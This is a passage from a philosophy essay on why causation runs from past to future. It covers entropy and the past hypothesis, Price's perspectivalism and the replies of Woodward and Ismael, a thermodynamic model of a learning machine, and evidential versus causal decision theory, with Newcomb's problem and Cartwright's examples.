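The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained entropy by counting arrangements of molecules. A gas has a macrostate, described by properties such as temperature and density, and a microstate, the exact position and velocity of every molecule. The entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates would produce it. In a box with only 100 molecules, there is one way for all of them to be in the left half, but about 10²⁹ ways for them to divide equally between the halves. If every arrangement is equally likely, an uneven gas will almost certainly spread out.

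Boltzmann's teacher and colleague Josef Loschmidt pointed out that this reasoning works equally well backwards. A standard toy model shows how. At each step, pick one of the 100 molecules at random and move it to the other half of the box. Suppose 80 are on the left now. The next count will be 79 with probability 0.8 and 81 with probability 0.2. For the previous count, we need two facts. There are 80/21 times as many arrangements with 79 on the left as with 80, and from 79 the chance of moving up to 80 is 0.21. So, if we know nothing except the present count,

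P(79 before | 80 now) = (80/21) × 0.21 = 0.8.

The gas was therefore probably more evenly spread a moment ago, just as it probably will be a moment from now. In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer similarly concludes that, on Boltzmann's probabilities alone, an ice cube in a pail of warm water almost certainly formed by itself out of water at a uniform temperature.

We can fix this by adding a fact about the past. If all 100 molecules were on the left 26 moves ago, the probability that the previous count was 81 rises to about 0.8. We could add such a fact for each system separately, for example by assuming that the pail contained a larger ice cube when someone sealed it. But, as Loewer notes, we would still get wrong answers about everything before the sealing. The same problem arises at every earlier time, so it is natural to add the fact at the beginning of the universe. In *Time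 and Chance*, Albert (2000) calls this assumption the "past hypothesis", a name he took from the physicist Richard Feynman. Loewer combines it with the dynamical laws and a uniform probability distribution over the microstates that the initial macrostate allows.

Loewer argues that the Past Hypothesis only places a condition at one end of time, and that this end can be called the "past" if memory, records and causation turn out to line up with it. On his account, the hypothesis doesn't assume the difference between past and future from the start, though its name may suggest that it does.

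The past hypothesis, that the universe began with low entropy, explains the direction of everyday processes only if the universe is still far from equilibrium, its state of maximum entropy. In the toy model, suppose all the molecules were on the left 10,000 moves ago. They have had plenty of time to spread evenly, so a present count of 80 is most likely a chance fluctuation, and the previous count was again probably 79. *Boltzmann Bridges* (2024) describes the same effect in a random walk and an idealised gas. If we fix the entropy at a past time and at present, the expected entropy can reach a maximum between the two and be falling now.

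### A tree that branches towards the future

Albert, Loewer and Douglas Kutach used the past hypothesis to explain why we can influence the future and not the past, although Kutach has since given up the view. They imagine the possible large-scale histories of the world as a tree. From the present, many different histories branch towards the future, because microscopic differences grow into large ones. Far fewer branch towards the past, because all must lead back to the same low-entropy beginning. Small local changes, which Albert calls causal handles, should then make a large difference to the future and almost none to the past.

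Records rule out many possible pasts, but only given assumptions about earlier conditions. Someone who sees a footprint on a beach can infer that a person walked there only by assuming that the sand was smooth and damp beforehand. Albert calls this a ready condition, and calls the past hypothesis the mother of all ready conditions. Loewer adds that the past hypothesis removes an obstacle to footprints and cameras being reliable, but does not by itself produce them.

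Loewer then gives a rule for what would happen if an agent made a decision D. He holds fixed the present macrostate M of the world and takes the probability of an outcome B to be P(B | M and D), where P already incorporates the laws and the past hypothesis. In the case of the woman with the lottery ticket, the organisers have written down yesterday's number, so M contains a record of it. Given that record and the past hypothesis, the probability that she won is close to 0 or close to 1. She doesn't know which, but it is the same for every decision open to her. No record of tomorrow's number exists, and buying a second ticket for that draw doubles her chance of winning.

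Jenann Ismael puts the point more generally in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*. The present macrostate together with the past hypothesis screens off the recorded past from what we do now, so once we take both into account, we can learn nothing more about that past from our actions. She also observes that the effects of an action are the later records of it. Footprints are a record of a walk across a beach, and a house is a longer-lasting record of the work of building it. On her account, we can affect only the future for the same reason that we have records only of the past.

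### Independent causes

Philosophers since Hans Reichenbach have looked for causal direction in statistics. Papineau (2022), in *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, gives an example with three variables. Suppose pupils at private schools get better exam results, but the advantage disappears when we compare children whose parents earn the same. Three causal structures would produce these correlations. Parental income could influence both the choice of school and the results, which is what we naturally conclude. Schooling could also influence parental income, which in turn influences results, or the chain could run from results to income to schooling.

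A factor that varies independently can show which way causation runs. Suppose the opening of a new private school nearby is correlated with where children go to school but not with their parents' income. If schooling influenced income, then whatever influenced schooling should be correlated with income too. The school's opening isn't, so schooling can't be the cause of income. A factor correlated only with exam results, such as illness on the day, would rule out the reversed chain in the same way.

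The two quantities A and B from the earlier example, whose measurements fitted either direction, give a simple illustration of the principle. If B = A + E and we can measure the independent source E, its covariance is 1 with B and 0 with A. If instead A = B/2 + F, the covariance of F is 0.5 with A and 0 with B. In each case the effect varies with something that the cause does not. Papineau adapts a criterion from the philosopher Daniel Hausman that does not refer to time, on which X causes a correlated variable Y exactly when everything that varies with X also varies with Y, but Y also varies with at least one thing that X does not.

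However, whichever equation is true, anyone can calculate A − B/2 from the same measurements, and the result always has a covariance of 0.5 with A and 0 with B. If it counted as a variable, the criterion would imply that A does not cause B even when it does. Only quantities with their own source in the world should count, and we cannot tell from the correlations which quantities those are.

Papineau himself thinks that causation is more fundamental than correlation, partly because correlations can mislead. If a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it equally by another, taking the drug will be uncorrelated with blood pressure even though the drug acts on it. He therefore identifies causal relations with underlying equations whose outside inputs, such as E, are independent of one another. On his account, these inputs come from random microscopic processes, and their independence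 gives the equations an order. The abundance of later traces that Lewis describes would then result from causal direction, so it couldn't be the source of that direction.

The past hypothesis may explain why inputs from separate places are independent beforehand, even though their results are so often correlated afterwards. A uniform distribution over initial microstates leaves the microscopic details of different regions uncorrelated at the start. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, Heitmann (2024) attempts a derivation of this kind by applying Albert and Loewer's probabilities to interventions. He aims to recover both causal graphs whose arrows point forwards in time and the principle that connects such graphs with statistical independence. If he is right, the independence of causes has the same explanation as the growth of entropy.

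### A stone in a pond

The physicist Carlo Rovelli connects causation with entropy more directly. In his example, a stone falls into a calm pond and ripples spread out. Suppose the stone had not fallen. If we keep the pond's earlier history, the water stays calm. If we keep its later history, we need a past in which undisturbed water formed circular ripples spreading from a single point. The laws of mechanics allow such a past, but it is extremely improbable. Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, argues that this is why we say the stone affected what came after it and not what came before.

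The ripples are a stage in the spread of the stone's energy, which is far greater than the thermal energy of a typical molecule. If it were no greater, the stone's arrival would have no detectable effect amid the random jostling of the water. There is also no entropy gradient when two stones collide without friction. We can say that without the collision the stones would always have had their earlier velocities, or that they would always have had their later ones, and nothing in the collision favours either statement.

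People still say that the collision caused the later velocities. Rovelli explains this by the agent's own direction in time, which he also traces to entropy. Memories are traces of the past and depend on its low entropy. Choosing does too, because a choice settles which of two large-scale futures will happen. This adds information to the macroscopic world, which requires the agent to give off heat. On Rovelli's view, entropy gives causation its direction both through the processes around us and through the agents who think about them.

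Rovelli concedes to causal perspectivalism that causal direction comes from us in frictionless collisions. Price and Weslake make a similar point against every account based on entropy. They argue that below the level at which statistics apply, such an account can only copy the direction of larger processes nearby, and the words "cause" and "effect" become labels, much as they were for Hume.

### A web instead of a tree?

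Mathias Frisch doubts that the past hypothesis produces a tree of possible histories. Price and Weslake describe an example of his in which a gas started out entirely in either the left or the right chamber of a container and has since spread through both. Microstates that came from the left may now differ only minutely from microstates that came from the right. A tiny change in the present would then go with a large difference in the past, so Albert and Loewer seem to have to say that someone could now cause the gas to have started in the other chamber. Such cases should be common, since things reach equilibrium all the time. The possible histories then look more like a web that branches toward both the past and the future.

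Defenders can reply that somebody usually knows where the gas started. A laboratory notebook or a technician's memory is part of the present macrostate, and holding it fixed also fixes where the gas started. This works for the recorded past, but much of the past has left no record anyone could find, and we don't think we can influence that either. Defenders could also say that nobody would know which molecule to move, but that would make influence over the past useless without ruling it out. Nobody knows which flap of a butterfly's wing will bring rain next month either, and we still count the rain as an effect.

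Price and Weslake have a more general objection. Suppose God tells us, as precisely as we like, what state the universe will be in fifteen billion years from now. This would restrict the future at least as severely as the past hypothesis restricts the past. Yet we would still make plans for the weekend, and it is hard to see why we shouldn't. By symmetry, they argue, a restriction on the distant past can't be what makes it absurd to act now in order to affect yesterday.

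A nearer restriction might even give us new kinds of control. The traveller in Aleppo, who is certain to meet Death at noon, has lost most of her options for the day, but she seems to have gained some control over which road Death took this morning. Price and Weslake think the past hypothesis should have similar consequences. Albert and Loewer allow that if you had just lifted your little finger, some atoms would have been in slightly different places billions of years ago. Those differences would have grown since, and might have changed distant parts of the present. Albert and Loewer can't rule out such changes by holding the rest of the present fixed, because that would assume part of what they want to explain.

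This last point is a good objection to Loewer's rule as it stands. The argument from a final state is weaker, because the past hypothesis has its effect through records, and God's announcement comes without any. To match our situation, we would have to imagine a world with as many reliable traces of next week as ours has of last week, including the winning lottery numbers already in print. Trying to win next week's draw might then seem as pointless as trying to win yesterday's. A final state fifteen billion years away need not leave any such traces now, just as the starting position in the toy model leaves traces after 26 moves but not after 10,000.

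Price and Weslake's example supports this reply. They stipulate that Death travels in disguise, so camera footage of the road would not reveal where he is heading. If the traveller could find out his destination before deciding, she would no longer appear to control his route. Those who think physics supplies the direction can therefore still link entropy to our powerlessness over the past, but only through what agents can find out before they act.

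Records also exist only on a large scale. Someone who could see every molecule would find no direction in the laws that govern them, so the causal arrow might come from the coarse way our senses divide up the world. Ismael raises this worry herself and concedes that some bizarre groupings of microstates would reverse the pattern. She replies that a turbine in a dam turns with the current because people built it to exploit the current. Similarly, she argues, creatures with senses and limbs evolved to exploit the information that an entropy gradient makes available, as when a fox takes a hole in the ground as a sign of a rodent. Microscopic detail would be of little use to the fox unless the fox had nearly all of it. Ismael also cites a physical model of a learning agent whose internal direction must follow the entropy gradient.

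This explains why we see the world as we do and why the pattern we see is real, but it does not make the direction independent of the large-scale description. Ismael accepts that her view is a kind of perspectivalism, though a "thoughtful" one, in which a point of view reveals something real.

### Is the agent's own direction still needed?

In another paper, *The Open Universe*, Ismael tries to derive what she calls the practical arrow, our sense that we can affect the future but not the past. An observer outside the universe could predict events without disturbing them, but we can't, because our predictions and decisions help shape what happens next. Ismael calls this interference. She argues that it runs towards the future because the interference effects of an action are records of it. An intelligent agent can anticipate these records and choose her actions accordingly. The derivation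 uses the entropy gradient and the fact that the agent is part of the world she represents, without assuming a causal arrow.

In *The practical arrow*, a 2022 reply to Ismael, Price accepts most of her argument but thinks it leaves something out, because being part of the world one represents is not enough for agency. He asks us to imagine angels, like those in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, who sit on the shoulders of people in Berlin and try to predict what they will do. He then supposes that an angel's predictions unsettle the person it watches, so that making a prediction sometimes makes it false. The angel now affects what it predicts, but it still wants nothing and decides nothing. A mind that predicted and affected its own body in the same way would have plenty of information about itself, but it would not be an agent and would have no sense of controlling the future. Price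 does not think Ismael would disagree, since her argument takes agency for granted.

He does disagree with her about the past. Suppose people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a particular kind of doughnut. Someone watching a woman choose that doughnut in a bakery could take her choice as a sign of a Berlin childhood. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she grew up. Physics supplies evidential links in both directions. Price explains why this one breaks as he did for the engraved medallion, by arguing that people deliberate just before they act, which disrupts an act's usual connections with the past. Without the agent's own direction in time, he argues, physics can't explain why we don't affect the past.

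Ismael has more of an answer than Price allows. School registers and old neighbours' memories settle where the woman grew up, and once we hold them fixed, her choice gives us no further evidence about it. The two explanations differ only when no such records survive. Suppose the registers have burned, the neighbours have died, and her taste in doughnuts is the last trace of her childhood. If that taste shows up in the large-scale state of her brain, Ismael can hold it fixed as well. If it doesn't, the connection between her choice and her childhood will break only if she decides by reflection and not by taste, which is Price's point. So physics explains why we can't influence the recorded past, but for some of the unrecorded past we still need to know how the agent decides.

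Price still allows that entropy explains why agents deliberate before they act, but he thinks the direction of an agent's influence could differ from the direction in which entropy increases. For example, an agent might act within a virtual world where entropy decreases toward what she calls the future.

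## Could two agents disagree about which event is the cause?

If our sense of what we can influence depends partly on the direction in which we deliberate, agents who deliberated in the opposite direction might give opposite answers about what causes what, and Price thinks they would. For all anyone knows, entropy may decrease in some distant region of the universe, by our reckoning of time. In a passage quoted in *How do causes depend on us?* (Ismael 2015), Price suggests that intelligent creatures there would probably have a sense of time opposite to ours, remembering events that we call future and deliberating about how to affect events that we call past.

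Price quotes Dummett's description of how such a world would look to us. A sapling shrinks until only a pip is left, and an apple forms around the pip. Later the apple rolls along the ground, gathers speed, bounces a few times and leaps up to a branch. Nothing that happened earlier, in our sense of time, would explain why it started rolling when it did. To someone who lived there, the apple fell from the tree and rolled to a stop.

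Price's argument has two premises. These creatures would take causes to lie in what we call the future and effects in what we call the past, and their view would be as valid as ours. If both premises are true, he concludes, causal direction depends on perspective, whether or not the creatures exist. He compares "cause" to "foreigner". People on each side of a border apply that word to those on the other side, and neither group is mistaken. Foreigners are still real, and Price likewise doesn't deny that there are causes.

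The apple example isn't enough to support the premise about validity. Suppose one of these creatures throws the apple and breaks a window. We would see the pieces of glass fly together and the apple return to her hand. But someone who thinks that causal direction follows the local entropy gradient can agree with her that the throw broke the window, and can expect her to agree with us about windows here, so there is no disagreement about which event is the cause. Dummett himself thought that the asymmetry is part of nature, and that even intelligent trees, which could watch but never act, would discover it.

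Two agents really disagree only if they judge the same events and the entropy gradient doesn't determine which event is the cause. Rovelli's frictionless collision, which has no entropy gradient, meets both conditions. We would say the collision caused the velocities we call later, and the reversed creatures would say it caused the velocities we call earlier. We could agree with Price that each answer is correct from its own standpoint, or we could say the collision has no causal direction.

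The nudged wine glass in *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* seems to show instead that a reversed world has no causal relations, but only if we make the nudge and work out what happens later in our own time direction. If one of the creatures nudged a fragment, she would work out what happens in the opposite direction, where the glass stays broken and one piece lies in a slightly different place. So the objection seems to assume the direction that Price is questioning.

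### Does an intervention need a direction?

Woodward denies that causal facts depend on who is acting. He thinks an action reveals a causal relation because of the action's own causal features, whether or not a human performs it. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, he accordingly argues that free action can't have the central place that older theories gave it. As with the patients whom treatment encouraged, the intervention on X must affect Y only through X, and whether Y would then change is a fact about X and Y.

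He also thinks the alternative is close to magic, because our abilities or beliefs would create a connection between X and Y. And he asks why animals would have evolved to tell causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations.

In his reply, written in 2014 and published in 2017, Price answers the evolutionary question by pointing to words like "here" and "now". An impersonal map of the world doesn't mark any place as "here", but a creature that has to find its way around needs to know where it is on the map. He also doesn't think that humans create causal connections, any more than they create people by calling them foreigners.

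His main reply is that there are at least two ways to decide what counts as an intervention. When we imagine intervening, we cut a variable off from its past and let its future vary. Reversed agents would cut it off from what we call its future and let what we call its past vary. We can't use Woodward's definition to choose between these, because, like Pearl's, it relies on a causal direction that is already given.

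A simple case shows the problem. A trolley rolls along a frictionless track at 2 metres per second. If x is its position at noon and y its position five seconds later, then

y = x + 10, or equally x = y − 10.

The trolley's speed is fixed, so if we place it at 3 metres at noon, it will be at 13 metres five seconds later. If a reversed agent places it at 13 metres at the later time, it must be at 3 metres at noon. The same equation describes both cases and doesn't specify which position an agent has set.

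Woodward can reply that the world contains more than this equation. In *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026) argue that our causal concepts exploit an "infrastructure" that the actual world happens to have, and that we shouldn't trust those concepts in worlds without it. This sensible advice doesn't cover Price's imagined region, where the infrastructure would be present but reversed. The reversed creatures there could rely on it just as we rely on ours.

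Price adds a case with two wormholes. Both lead to the same remote region, but a clock sent through one comes out running in the opposite direction from a clock sent through the other. What we could change there by changing something else depends on which wormhole we use. Price thinks this creates a dilemma for Woodward. If Woodward extends causal claims to remote places by imagining what we could do there, he relies on our standpoint. If he doesn't, he can't know that causes run from past to future in a distant galaxy.

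The dilemma is less severe if the remote region has its own entropy gradient, which would give us a reason to prefer one answer. If it has none, Price seems right that there is no single answer. His reply therefore shows that the definition of an intervention has no direction in time, but it doesn't rule out a direction that comes from physical facts such as an entropy gradient.

### How can a concept depend on its users?

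Ismael accepts that reversed creatures are possible but thinks Price misdescribes what follows from this. A concept can depend on its users in several ways, and only some of these ways imply that a claim using the concept is partly about the speaker.

Some words, such as "us", openly refer to whoever is speaking. Others, such as "nearby", depend on a location that the speaker needn't mention. In both cases a competent speaker knows that the reference changes from one person to another. If "cause" worked like this, a scientist investigating the causes of a disease would be investigating herself as well, and Woodward's complaint would be justified.

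A concept can also depend on us in what Ismael calls a pragmatic way. Visible light, for example, is electromagnetic radiation with wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. Whether a lamp emits such radiation doesn't depend on eyes, but only facts about eyes explain why people have a special word for that band. Ismael thinks that claims about causes are likewise objective, but that explaining why we are interested in this relation, and not its reverse, requires facts about us.

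Ismael borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to test whether "cause" changes its reference. On another planet, a liquid that isn't H₂O fills the lakes and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers say it isn't water, because our word refers to the liquid that does these things on our planet. Similarly, the reversed creatures may not be talking about causes. When Ismael put the case to students and friends, most of those without a prior theory had no firm intuition, and the rest disagreed. She concludes that ordinary usage doesn't settle the question, since nobody has needed to talk to such creatures.

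She prefers a comparison with simultaneity. In Einstein's theory of relativity, whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference, which is given by a state of motion. Nobody could learn this by studying the word "simultaneous". Yet whether two events are simultaneous in a given frame is objective, and physicists can also say what stays the same in all frames.

For causation, the frame is a choice of which variables to treat as set from outside the model and which to treat as determined within it. Pearl calls these exogenous and endogenous variables, and holds that this choice gives cause and effect their direction. With the trolley, we can treat either x or y as exogenous, and the two positions differ by 10 metres either way. So Ismael agrees with Price about why people think causally in the direction they do, and with Woodward about what makes their causal claims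 true.

Causal claims that depend on the agent in this way are still objective, because a good deal remains when we remove our standpoint. Ismael contrasts this with the value of a dollar, of which almost nothing would remain without human practices.

The comparison with relativity is limited because the two causal frames are not equally useful in a given place, whereas all frames in uniform motion serve equally well for stating the laws of physics. We could treat the final state of the air in a smoky room as set from outside and calculate the earlier states from it. But shifting a few molecules at the end would usually give a past in which the smoke never gathered at its source, much as a similar change did with Elga's egg. Only the trolley is equally manageable in both directions. Ismael's later *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* takes account of this difference and finds an objective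 asymmetry in the thermodynamic gradient.

### A machine that learns what returns

Price and Woodward argue about agents without saying what an agent has to be physically. In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) describe a simple machine that learns causal relations. It has sensors that the outside world can change, actuators that change the outside world, a memory that records what both have done, and a learner that looks for relations between the records. A low-entropy power source keeps the machine out of thermal equilibrium, where it would stop working.

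The machine fires particles at a potential hill, a region that a particle needs a certain energy to cross. A low-energy particle turns round and comes back. A high-energy particle crosses the hill and enters an absorber on the far side. When the machine fires, it records 1 for a low-energy particle and 0 for a high-energy one. Its sensor then records 1 if a particle comes back and 0 if none does. A 1 in the sensor record counts as a reward.

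At first the machine fires high- and low-energy particles equally often, so about half of them return. The learner finds that the 1s in the two records tend to occur together, and the machine then uses its power source to fire a larger share of low-energy particles. If 95 per cent of the particles it fires are low-energy, about 95 per cent will return. The machine has learned something about the hill from its two records alone.

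Milburn and Shrapnel suggest one way for the learner to work. It copies each action to an internal emulator, which predicts what the sensor will record. A comparator checks the prediction against the actual record, and the emulator changes its rule when the two differ. In another of their examples, the machine has two actuators, each of which can be on or off, and the sensor responds only when exactly one of them is on. There are 16 possible rules connecting two such inputs to one yes-or-no output. To be 99 per cent sure that any rule that fits all the data is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, a standard result in learning theory requires

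(1/0.05) × (ln 100 + ln 16) ≈ 148 trials.

According to Milburn and Shrapnel, the machine treats firing as the cause and the return as the effect because actuators and sensors differ thermodynamically. They model each as a device with a low and a high energy level. An actuator starts in the high level and does work on the world when it fires and drops to the low one. A sensor starts in the low level, and the world does work on it by pushing it to the high one. The power source then restores both to their starting states.

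Neither device can be perfect, because random disturbances sometimes move it to the wrong level. If a waiting actuator is ten times as likely to be in the high level as in the low one, in the model it fails to fire about once in 11 attempts. Better performance requires a lower-entropy power source.

They claim that reversing time would turn actuators into sensors and sensors into actuators. This is right about the exchange of energy, because a film of an actuator doing work on the world, played backwards, shows the world doing work on the actuator. The claim is less clear for a device that is only waiting, since an actuator that spends ten-elevenths of its time in the high level also does so in the reversed film. The direction therefore comes from what happens when the devices operate and from the power supply that resets them.

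The machine is also a concrete example of the idea that entropy gives causation its direction partly through the agent. In *The two thermodynamic roots of causation*, Rovelli considers this route the crucial one.

### Inside and outside the machine

Milburn and Shrapnel contrast an inside and an outside description of the machine. The inside description uses the machine's records and includes a learned relation between firing and return. An outside observer without the records sees a source of particles, driven by a power supply, and an absorber that is warming up. In the example above, the share of high-energy particles falls from 50 to 5 per cent, so the absorber warms at a tenth of the original rate. The entropy of each emission falls from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits. Milburn and Shrapnel say causal relations play no part in the outside description.

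That seems too strong. An outside experimenter could switch off the power supply several times and notice that the absorber warmed faster each time. She would have discovered a causal relation without reading the machine's memory. The outside description lacks causes mainly because the observer only watches, not because the observer is outside.

They also call causal relations perspectival because each machine's random history gives it a unique internal state. But machines with different histories would still learn the same thing about the hill, so different memories alone would not make them disagree about causes.

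The reversed version of the machine comes closer to Price's case. Milburn and Shrapnel exchange the sensors and actuators and replace the distant absorber with an emitter. A low-energy particle still leaves the machine and comes back. Suppose it leaves at noon by our clock and returns two seconds later. We would say the departure caused the return. For the reversed machine, the event at two seconds past noon is the firing and the event at noon is the return. It would learn the same rule, that low-energy particles come back, but apply it to the two events in the opposite order.

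Milburn and Shrapnel speculate that no agent could tell from its own learning which way time runs in the universe as a whole. But the two machines' records would not match completely, because the reversed machine would occasionally detect a high-energy particle that it had not fired and that had come from the distant emitter.

Milburn and Shrapnel acknowledge one important shortcoming, which Price pointed out to them. In their simplest examples, the machine picks its actions at random. An onlooker could assign equal probabilities to the possible actions, but the machine assigns no probability to its own next action. The machine controls only the emulator's response to the actions. Milburn and Shrapnel conclude that it is too simple to explain what Ramsey meant when he called his present action the only ultimate contingency. The machine can still learn causal relations in a particular direction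 without deliberating. This counts against the idea that causal direction requires deliberation, unless we refuse to call what the machine has learned causal.

### Disagreeing about direction and disagreeing about what works

In *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) use the machine to answer the objection that perspectivalism makes causation subjective. Machines with the same kinds of sensors, actuators and learner should reach the same causal model of a system, apart from small errors, even though their records differ. These machines share a perspective. Humans also share one, which is why they generally agree about causes.

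Agreement is not enough for objectivity, since two thermometers with the same fault also agree. The machines' agreement is better evidence of it because their predictions can fail when tested on the hill. If a machine predicted that high-energy particles would return, it would lose its reward. So the world explains part of what Evans and colleagues attribute to the shared perspective.

They describe two ways agents could fail to share a perspective. Agents in parts of the universe with opposite entropy gradients would disagree about the direction of causal relations. Agents with different equipment would disagree about which causal relations exist. For example, a machine that can only emit and detect light will learn how light behaves and miss everything else. Scientific instruments extend what an agent can do and detect, but the agent still has some particular set of abilities.

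These differences don't support the same conclusion. A machine that works with light and one that works with sound could combine their results without either retracting anything. Each has found relations that the other can't use, because the relations an agent can exploit depend on the actions available to it. But opposed agents who judge the same collision give incompatible answers, unless each answer is relative to a standpoint.

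When Price looks for everyday examples of perspective, he conflates disagreement about whether one event caused another with disagreement about which event is the cause. He takes up Woodward's case of a patient who dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but we don't normally say that the stranger's staying at home caused the death, because we don't regard the visit as a serious possibility, though someone else might. This shows that causal judgements vary with what people treat as open to choice. But neither side thinks the death caused the stranger to stay at home, so the example doesn't support the claim that causal direction varies. That claim still depends on the reversed creatures.

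### Who can choose which end?

Recent work in quantum theory gives a more exact way to describe opposed agents. An operational theory describes an experiment by what goes into each piece of apparatus, what comes out, and with what probability. Physicists usually write such theories so that they run forwards in time. *Operationalism, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (Hardy, 2026) sets out a version that mostly treats the two directions of time alike. Hardy proves that this version is equivalent to the usual one for operations whose inputs all come before their outputs.

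If the two versions are equivalent, the direction of signalling depends on which end of a process someone can select. Choosing how an experiment starts is called preselection, and choosing how it ends is called postselection.

Suppose a noisy wire has one bit, a 0 or a 1, at its early end and another at its late end. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two match 90 per cent of the time. If an agent can set the early bit to 1, she raises the probability that the late bit is 1 from 50 to 90 per cent, so she can send a signal forwards. With the same statistics, an agent who can set the late bit to 1 raises the probability that the early bit is 1 by the same amount, so she can send a signal backwards.

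Experimenters do postselect, but usually by discarding results. Out of 1,000 runs, they might keep only the 500 or so in which the late bit was 1, and the early bit would have been 1 in about 450 of those. This sends no message into the past, because a person at the early end who wrote down every bit would still have about 500 ones and 500 zeros. To send a signal backward, someone would have to fix the late bit in every run, as we can fix the early one.

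Hardy asks why we can preselect. Part of the answer must be thermodynamic, because setting a bit to 1 regardless of its previous value erases that value, which gives off heat. Milburn and Shrapnel make the same point about memory, which a machine can reset only if it has a low-entropy source. An agent with the opposite entropy gradient could fix the ends that we call late.

Suppose that a human and one of Price's reversed creatures can both reach the same error-free wire, whose early and late bits always match. If the human tries to set the early bit to 1 and the creature tries to set the late bit to 0, they can't both succeed. At most one of them can have complete control over the wire, and which one has it doesn't depend on anyone's standpoint. They could disagree indefinitely about a distant collision, but with this wire at least one of them would have to give up a claim to control.

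## Is a choice evidence about what happened before it?

An agent's act can give her evidence about the past even when it gives her no control over the past. The two main theories of rational choice differ on whether she should take that evidence into account when she decides what to do.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news. It values an act A by averaging over the possible outcomes O, weighting each by its probability given the act:

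V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O),

where u(O), the utility of an outcome, measures how much the agent wants it. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. It considers the different ways K that matters outside the agent's influence might stand, including how outcomes depend on what she does. Each K keeps the same probability whichever act she is considering:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K).

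The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this kind of formula to Brian Skyrms and David Lewis. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts the difference between EDT and CDT in statisticians' terms. EDT uses the average utility of the people who actually perform an act, while CDT uses the average utility that would result if an intervention made everyone perform it.

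### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two theories conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before she began deliberating, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. She knows all this, and that the predictor has correctly forecast the choices of 90 per cent of the people who took one box and 90 per cent of those who took both.

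| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we measure utility in dollars, EDT gives

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

For CDT, the opaque box is already either full or empty, and nothing she does now will change that. If p is her probability that it is full, then

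U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

The theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance, because EDT favours one box once the accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, has called even the version with 90 per cent accuracy science fiction. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could build a good enough predictor with present technology, using statistical patterns in people's histories and in the results of the examination. Neal thinks only near-perfect forecasts would require something fantastic, such as simulating the participant's thoughts.

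People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so leave with $900,000 on average, while those who take two leave with $101,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the people who took one box mostly found a million dollars waiting for them, and every one of them could have had $1,000 more. They can also agree that it would be wise for people to become the sort who take one box, if they could do so before the predictor examines them. The average winnings show which kind of person does better, but not which act is better once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, so they won't persuade anyone who thinks the question is about the act.

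### Why an agent needs more than correlations

In 1979 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright received a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. It said that people with its policies live longer, on average, than people insured by commercial companies, but that it wouldn't be true to say she would live longer if she bought one. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright 1979) uses this letter to argue against Russell. Buying a policy is a bad strategy for living longer and giving up smoking is a good one, and this is a fact whatever anyone wants or believes. But correlations alone don't distinguish the two strategies, since both are correlated with longer lives. So there must be causal laws as well as laws of association.

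Her positive proposal shows where the causal knowledge comes in. To find out whether a strategy S promotes a goal G, divide the population into groups K that are alike in every other cause of G. Compare the probability of G with and without S inside each group, then average over the groups using P(K), their share of the whole population. S is effective if

Σ P(G | S and K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K).

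The choice of groups can reverse the answer. Cartwright's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the university overall accepted a smaller proportion of women than of men. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two departments, and one accepts 60 per cent of applicants while the other accepts 20 per cent. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first, and the rest to the second, the university accepts 52 men and 28 women, although neither department treats them differently. Dividing applicants by department seems to clear the university of discrimination. Dividing them by how well they roller-skate would not, even if the figures were the same, because nobody believes that skating affects admission. So we have to know some causes already to decide which groups are relevant.

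This is a strong argument that agents need causal knowledge, but it is less clear that it shows causal direction belongs to the world. In *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, a 2006 talk, Ismael and Price compare it with an argument by the philosopher John Perry that nobody could act without thoughts involving "I", "here" and "now". Few people conclude from Perry's argument that some places are objectively "here", and Ismael and Price suggest that agents may need causal notions for a similar reason. The comparison weakens Cartwright's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because all human buyers of TIAA policies are in the same position, and the policy doesn't lengthen any of their lives.

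### The smoking gene

The usual example of a choice that is correlated with the past but doesn't affect it involves a gene. Suppose that the gene causes cancer and also disposes people to smoke, but that smoking itself is harmless. Twenty per cent of people carry it, and 90 per cent of carriers smoke, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Smokers then make up 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent of the population, so

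P(gene | smoke) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

P(gene | no smoking) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03.

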